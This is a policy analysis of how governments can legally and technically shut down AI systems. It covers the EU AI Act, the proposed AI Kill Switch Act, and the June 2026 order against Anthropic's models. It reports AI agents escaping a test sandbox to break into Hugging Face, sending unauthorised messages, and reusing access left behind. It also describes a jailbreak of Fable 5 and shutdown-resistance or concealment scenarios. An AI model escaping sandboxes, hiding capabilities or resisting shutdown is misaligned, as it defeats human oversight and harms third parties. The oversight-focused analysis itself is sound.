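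The worst harm from AI, such as a large-scale loss of control, might happen only once. Doctors could compare thousands of Vioxx patients with thousands of others, and aviation authorities recognised a pattern after a second crash. With AI, officials might be unable to wait for a second case, so they would have to rely on smaller incidents and on tests, which may not resemble the real event.

In other ways, AI is easier to study. Graham's team needed nearly three years to measure the risk from Vioxx, whereas testers can run the same model thousands of times and read a record of each run. When the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, it could estimate how often they occurred under those conditions without waiting for accidents. A developer can also pause a model on its own servers for an hour and restart it, which is far less disruptive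 than grounding a fleet. That lowers C and so reduces the evidence needed for a first, temporary halt, until so many people depend on the model that even an hour without it does serious harm.

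## Which laws let a government stop an AI system

Officials who conclude that the evidence justifies a halt also need the legal power to order one. By early December 2026, the European Union had a law that let officials take an AI model off the market. The United States had no law written for that purpose, although members of Congress and California's governor had proposed several. The table compares the EU's power with two American proposals for emergency shutdowns.

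| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress) | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2 August 2026 | Bill in a House committee | Published 18 November 2026 |
| Trigger | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | A "covered incident" has occurred | An emergency, which the announcement does not define |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state |
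| Speed | No deadline | No waiting period after the Secretary's finding | Immediate |
| Possible orders | Reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Anything from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown | Shutdown |
| Appeal | EU courts | The Secretary, a federal appeals court, or both | Not in the announcement |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $20 million a day for defying an order | Not in the announcement |
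| What falls outside | Models not on the EU market, perhaps including internal-only ones | Incidents during structured testing; companies that earn under $500 million from the technology | Not in the announcement |

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. *Article 93* (European Commission) allows it to request that a company comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine, so a request works much like an order. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the AI Office first demands information, then evaluates the model and finally requests measures.

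Under Article 93, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can demand measures to reduce a risk, but the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. A structured dialogue with the provider is optional. Providers have procedural rights, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* traces to the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. That regulation normally gives a provider at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, with an exception for urgent cases. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore request a withdrawal within days or hours. The provider could challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

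The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with companies, which it calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough. If a company offers to reduce a risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This approach suits harm that builds up slowly, but in a sudden incident a company could use the dialogue to delay enforcement.

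So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. On 11 September, after further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. No recall had followed when Cornelißen wrote two days later.

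The AI Office may also lack the people to act quickly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under that act, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

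A recall would also apply only to the EU market, so customers elsewhere could keep using the model. National authorities will be able to restrict or recall "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, if their makers ignore formal requirements. But the EU has postponed the main duties for those systems to 2027 and 2028.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The European Commission describes the rules as applying to companies that place models on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model to itself can argue that they don't apply. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns developers not to rely on this argument. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways the act might cover internal use, but also exceptions that a developer could invoke, above all the one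 for scientific research. Even if the act applies, withdrawing a model from the market has no effect when nobody outside the company has it. The Commission would have to demand measures to reduce the risk, and it can do that only after an evaluation.

### Laws that American officials can borrow

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop two of Anthropic's models. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that the government had to improvise with powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind", and that the company got no due process. It considers this a serious problem even if the decision itself was right.

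Other existing laws fit no better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but only if the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act helps the government direct production and gather information from industry, but doesn't clearly let it ban a product. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. That might cover a chatbot that misleads customers, but it is an awkward basis for stopping an agent that breaks into another company. Regulators of cars and medical devices can order recalls, but only of products in their own fields. A victim such as Hugging Face could ask a court for an injunction, but only after it learned whom to sue.

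President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a review of new models before release. It asks companies to share these models with the government for up to 30 days, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The review could give officials early warning of a dangerous capability, but it is voluntary, so a company that disliked the outcome could release its model anyway. It would also probably miss models that a company never plans to release.

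### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

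The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power if the company operates the technology, offers it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules requiring these companies to keep a working means of shutting their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might suspend a few accounts rather than the whole system.

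The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds, and all exclude anything that happens during testing:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
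- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires damage, so the Secretary could act on a warning incident that caused none. The fourth is so broad that it might cover an agent that ignored an instruction while booking a flight.

However, the Secretary could not order a halt based on a prediction alone. If tests showed that a model could help terrorists design a pathogen, the Secretary would have to wait until the model had done one of the four things in actual use, and by then the pathogen might exist. The rule for acting under uncertainty would allow a halt whenever the expected harm was large enough, even if no incident had happened. The restriction does protect companies from an official who shuts down a product on a hunch or to punish its maker. Congress could keep much of that protection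 and still allow a short halt on strong evidence of imminent danger. The phrase "credible risk" is already in the bill, but only in the part about which shutdown tools companies should have ready.

This limit also weakens one of the sponsors' arguments. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both of the summer's events, and attributes the order against Anthropic to its models' advanced hacking capabilities. But a dangerous capability is a covered incident only if the model hides it, so on that account the bill would not have authorised the order.

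The bill may not cover open-weight models either. It covers companies that offer their technology through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", and offering a model as a download may not count. Even if it did, the developer could not shut down other people's copies.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in began during an internal evaluation and mainly involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers technology offered to third parties, so the break-in could fall outside it on two grounds.

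The harder obstacle is that the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing." The agents were taking ExploitGym, a structured test in the ordinary sense, when they left their sandbox. OpenAI's lawyers could also point to the bill's definition of red-teaming as structured testing that, among other things, takes place in a controlled environment. The drafters would not have needed that condition if all structured testing had to be controlled. "Other structured testing" therefore seems to include uncontrolled tests, which would cover this one.

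The government could reply that the agents' conduct at Hugging Face took place outside the test. OpenAI had set up the test in a sandbox, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. The exclusion is sensible because it lets companies provoke bad behaviour safely and learn from it. If it also protected a real attack on another company, developers could avoid an order by calling their riskiest work an evaluation. The government's reading is reasonable, but OpenAI's is closer to the law's wording, and a court might well prefer it. Congress could settle the matter by excluding only tests that stay within a controlled environment.

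The second ground is the requirement that a covered company offer "such technology" to third parties. OpenAI's research model had no customers and no revenue, so if "such technology" means the specific model, OpenAI was not a covered company for that model.

But the phrase may refer to a company's large AI systems in general. OpenAI sells access to other models, so it could qualify through them. The research model would then count as covered technology if its training had cost enough, because that definition does not require a model to be released. The revenue rule supports this broader reading. If the $500 million had to come from one model in the previous calendar year, a model released in March would be exempt until at least the following January. Congress is very unlikely to have meant to exempt every new model, so the government has the better argument on this point.

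The bill would let the Secretary update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology by rule, which could remove any doubt about whether internal-only models are covered. It does not list the definition of a covered incident among those the Secretary can update, so changing the testing exclusion would probably require Congress to act.

A shutdown order could not have prevented the break-in unless someone had reported the earlier warnings. Nobody knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible until 20 July, and by then the company had begun stopping them. The power might have helped afterwards. On 29 July, OpenAI found one more version of the model family to shut down, and the bill would have required the government to verify that the company had carried out an order, by inspecting its premises or data if necessary.

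### Reports, appeals and fines

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The deadline could have been earlier, because an OpenAI team noticed the unauthorised messages around 26 May. They had begun that month during a training run, which is arguably not testing. If the messages counted as a loss-of-control scenario and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. The bill would also let the Secretary investigate and demand documents and testimony without waiting for a report.

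A company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The text does not appear to require the company to ask the Secretary first. It also does not address whether the court can suspend the order while it considers the case, although federal appeals courts generally have that power.

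An appeal that automatically suspended the order could add a week to the delay (the 48 hours plus the five days). If the harm doubled daily, it would grow 128-fold in that week. But if the order stays in force during an appeal, a company with a safe product could lose a week's business to a mistaken order, and the bill includes no compensation.

The fines would be up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the fine would take about 15% of revenue, and it might be cheaper to keep the system running. The EU's maximum fine is larger for the largest companies. Christoph estimates it at over €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent,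 which the American fine would take well over a year to reach at $20 million a day. The Secretary would also have to give the company notice and a chance at a hearing before fining it. For a quick result, the government would probably rely on the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

One exception could undermine the bill's main requirement. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late form or a faulty log, but if a company's off switch failed during an emergency, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch before any fine applied.

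### Proposals from California and the Senate

California's current frontier AI law, SB 53, requires reports but gives the state no power to shut a model down. On 18 November, state experts recommended changing this, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They want companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state to have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit AI systems that design their own successors. Independent testing would apply throughout training, development and deployment, so it could start well before a model is sold. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

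Congress might override parts of such a law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a rival federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reported. Shutdowns aren't on that list, but without audits and reports California would have less information for deciding whether to order one. An outline Trahan released on 19 November would instead let states keep stricter laws. The FRONTIER Act also avoids the dispute over internal-only models, because its definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on whether the developer sells the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing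 operations.

In September, senators were discussing a law that could let the government act before an AI model's release. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. This power could cover the case the AI Kill Switch Act misses, where tests reveal a danger but nothing has happened yet. The draft would also override state AI laws.

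Another group in the House has so far released only an outline, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced on 19 November. The outline gives officials no power to stop an AI system unless Congress passes a bill based on it.

### A ban instead of an off switch

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest, but it has not become law. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Officials could act before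 an incident because building a prohibited system would itself be illegal.

That removes the problem of acting too late, but the law then depends heavily on how it defines a prohibited system. A narrow definition might miss a dangerous model until it was already running. A broad one would ban products that people use safely, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill's definition is so broad it would criminalise today's AI. A company that disagreed about whether its model had a "precursor" trait would have strong reasons to go to court, and the model might stay in use during the case unless the law or a judge required a pause.

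## The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a widely used frontier model offline for the first time. It used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology companies may send abroad. Anthropic had released the model in two versions on 9 June, and both went offline on 12 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending software.

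### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

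Accounts of the next few hours conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call (Washington time) that it had 90 minutes to take both versions down, and was given no details of the threat. Anthropic kept them running until a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic announced the suspension at about 8:50 p.m., according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

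| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Launch until Amazon warns officials | 9 to 11 June | 2 days |
| Warning until the order | 11 June to 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | About 1 day |
| Order until both models are offline | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. to about 10 p.m. | Under 5 hours |
| Order until some organisations may use Mythos 5 again | 12 to 26 June | 14 days |
| Order until Fable 5 returns | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |

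The execution lag was therefore less than five hours, though Anthropic's engineers could have started preparing after the 1 p.m. call. Conditions also made the shutdown easier. The models ran on central servers, so Anthropic only had to close its own service and ask cloud companies to do the same. Amazon's cloud business cut off all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Fable 5 was only three days old, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. A model that hospitals had relied on for years would have been much harder to switch off in an evening.

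Anthropic also had strong reasons to obey. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the company's plans to go public. Even so, Anthropic had refused to withdraw the models when officials only asked. An operator beyond the reach of American penalties could have refused the order too.

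### Who kept access

Anthropic cut off every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but some organisations kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been sharing it since April through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and agencies that defend important software. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they still had access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join, learned that it would not get access. Lutnick's letter named only the two newer models, so Anthropic apparently decided for itself who could keep the older one.

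The order also cut off parts of the government's own National Security Agency (NSA) from Mythos 5, although they may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

The order also did not require Anthropic to stop running the models. It barred foreign nationals from using them, so the company's American employees could lawfully have continued to use them. Such a ban may be enough when the danger is misuse by outsiders, but it would do little about a loss of control like the one at OpenAI in July, where the agents were running inside the company that built them.

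### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter applied to all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world.

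The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents, but it still covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by suspending access for everyone.

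Lawyers disagree about whether using a model counts as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal framework plausible. A model's trained parameters are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer types a question. The government could argue that the model's answers are also technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. In January, however, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks it did so because the controls have not traditionally covered such use.

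*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. It notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers. One of the rules he cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order also covered citizens of American allies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

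The case for the order is that export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, as the export lawyer Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. They are meant for technology like a model that can find and exploit software flaws for either defence or attack. This is a good argument for giving the government power to restrict such models, but it doesn't settle whether Congress had already done so.

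### What officials feared

Officials' most concrete concern was the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's finding, and the agency concluded that users could get past the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

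Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason for the order, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The letter did not explain why that risk was serious enough to justify the order. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence about the jailbreak.

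A third concern was that China-linked hackers might already have had access. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributed this suspicion to one unnamed person and could not establish which group was involved or how it had gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order. Reports differ on what the group did. Albergotti wrote that it had accessed Mythos, which would suggest a leak from one of the chosen organisations. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, summarised the same outlet's reporting as a suspicion that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, which would suggest a weakness in Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*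 (2026) later gave Chinese access as the reason for the order but offered no further evidence.

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before the launch. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being its only cause.

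### A narrow flaw, or a sign of worse ones

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than the model's hacking abilities in general. Amazon's researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, three less capable ones (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration.

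If that is right, the order prevented very little harm from this jailbreak. When an attacker can get the same help from a rival's product, L, the loss that a halt prevents in the rule for acting under uncertainty, is close to zero. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need.

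However, Anthropic's tests show only what this jailbreak unlocked. Officials could reasonably worry that safeguards that failed within two days would fail again, and that the next jailbreak would unlock something worse. Anthropic itself considered the underlying model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release, and it expects somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A bad enough jailbreak could make L very large.

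But that worry was just as strong on 9 June. The government had helped to test the safeguards and, according to a source close to Anthropic, had not objected to the release. Amazon's discovery should have raised officials' estimate of the danger somewhat, but how much depends on how surprising it was. Anthropic had said at the launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable with current methods. Its testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work.

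In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such evaluations came from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from the centre tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view accurately, the case for the order is considerably weaker. The public evidence gives little reason to think that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models that stayed online, though it doesn't prove that Fable 5 was safe.

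### Was the procedure fair?

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Other critics suspected that the order came from a government grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or the result of extreme hawkishness about national security.

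Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute and said the government had acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Officials also said no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why they singled out one company. But that explanation is based on the model's full abilities, and the jailbreak had unlocked only things that weaker models could do.

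Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem, and which criteria would decide when the restrictions ended. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

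Kessler confirmed in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require a review. A review could have slowed a response to a real emergency. Reviewers might also have noticed that the order would take Mythos 5 away from the NSA.

Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that sets out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Days before the order, Amodei published an essay, quoted by Rozenshtein, that called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Under that proposal, an independent assessor would have examined Amazon's report before anyone ordered a shutdown. That could still be quick if the assessor already knew the model and could order a brief pause during its review.

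### Nineteen days to bring Fable 5 back

Restoring Fable 5 took more than 90 times as long as switching it off. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within two days, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Some officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. A halt that is technically easy to reverse can therefore last for weeks if nobody has agreed beforehand on the conditions for ending it.

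Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because officials could choose who used it. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he could change the list at any time.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June but kept the option of reimposing them. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

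Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, including to foreign nationals. Because the order had been about foreign access, this suggests that officials were mainly concerned with the safeguards and used nationality because export law let them act on that basis. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what had changed to address the department's concerns about foreign users.

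Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. If the scale had existed on 12 June, officials and the company could at least have argued about the same questions.

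In response to the order, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, and several European politicians called for AI that Washington could not switch off. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the US government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "optimal", but the company complied without being ordered to. In July, Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share new models with the government before release, a step that is officially voluntary.

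## What it takes to switch a system off

The June order took two Anthropic models offline in less than five hours, partly because one company could cut off every user. How quickly and completely another model could be shut down depends mostly on who has its parameters and whose machines it runs on.

| Where the model runs | What responders must find | Who must cooperate | What they can stop | What remains |
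|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer's own servers | Every running copy and version | The developer | All use of the model | Stored parameters, and anything agents left on other systems |
| Several cloud providers, inside customers' products | Every route by which customers reach it | The developer, cloud providers and resellers | All use of the model | Half-finished tasks and services that no longer work |
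| Many people's machines, as an open-weight model | Download sites, large operators and altered versions | Download sites, cloud providers and many governments | Downloads from major sites and use on major clouds | Private copies |
| Unidentified machines, without permission | The machines themselves | Network companies, cloud providers, the machines' owners and foreign governments | The copies they locate | Any copy they miss |

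### On the developer's own servers

A large model runs on many computers at once, so unplugging one of them will not stop it. Its developer can shut it down with software commands, but only where the developer knows it is running. The same model may be in training, in several tests and in use by staff as a coding assistant, and each of these may involve a slightly different version. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI at first missed one of the versions it had to shut down.

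OpenAI stopped only some of its research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its frontier models in research jobs where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It checked each job separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused one type of training on models it planned to release. On 18 August, many jobs involving its forthcoming Astra models were still waiting for stronger security, and its largest planned training run of that type was on hold. Restarting took much longer than stopping, as it did with Fable 5.

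Companies can also stop the agents they use. Axios describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade such controls.

Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. In July, a second OpenAI model used access that earlier agents had left behind. Responders therefore have to clean up affected systems as well as end the runs.

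### Inside other companies' products

Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other companies built the model into their own products. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, offered it in ten places, including its website, its phone apps and several programs for writing software (GitHub, 2026). On 12 June, GitHub suspended Fable 5 in all ten but kept Anthropic's other models available.

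In June, Anthropic passed a halt on to its cloud providers. If a developer refused to do this, officials might have to order each provider to cut off the model, and they would first need to know which providers offered it. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 on its own services first, and could tell cloud customers only that access would return "as quickly as possible".

Accidental faults spread along the same chain. On 30 July a problem at GitHub's model supplier made Fable 5 unreliable in GitHub's products, according to GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026). Businesses therefore have reason to prepare for the sudden loss of a model even if they don't expect a government to order a halt.

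### When a model disappears from working systems

Switching off a model affects businesses differently depending on how they use it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, explains that a program sending direct requests to an unavailable model gets an error immediately, so staff notice. An agent in the middle of a task may stall or repeat itself without an obvious error. If a bank's agent stopped after updating half of a set of customer records, staff would have to work out which half before finishing the job.

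In June, the British MP Alistair Carns said that UK hospitals had been piloting the model that went offline (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*). A hospital can abandon a pilot fairly easily while its staff still know the old procedure. Removing a model from an established system is harder, and Anthropic has announced a partnership with the IT company DXC to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

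When a model is withdrawn in an emergency, customers lose the time they would normally have to test a replacement. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire six models on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each. Customers had a month to test the replacements. In June they had no such notice, so they could rely only on tests they had already done.

In *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester recommends three preparations: software that can redirect requests to another provider, fallback models tested in advance, and a list of every process tied to a single model. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, writing for the research firm Gartner, advise companies to choose fallbacks based on the risk of each task instead of accepting the supplier's automatic replacement. For example, a hospital might let an older model draft appointment letters but have pharmacists check drug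 doses by hand until someone has tested the replacement.

A fallback from the same developer may have the same fault. If customers had depended on the family of internal models that OpenAI shut down in July, another model from that family would have been useless as a fallback. A model from a different developer is less likely to share the fault, but it may need more testing because it behaves less like the original.

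Developers can also restrict part of a model and leave the rest running. Free Press Journal reported that when Fable 5 returned in July, requests that its safeguards blocked went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A developer could also cut an agent off from the internet but let it keep answering questions. This works if responders know which ability is dangerous and can block it reliably. If they don't know why a model is misbehaving, they have little basis for deciding which parts are safe to leave on.

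Officials also need less evidence to justify a halt when they have a good fallback. In the earlier drug-dosing example, a tested fallback that cut the cost of a suspension from $10 million to $2 million would lower the threshold from 5% to about 1%. Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about power and communications networks, saying that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable.

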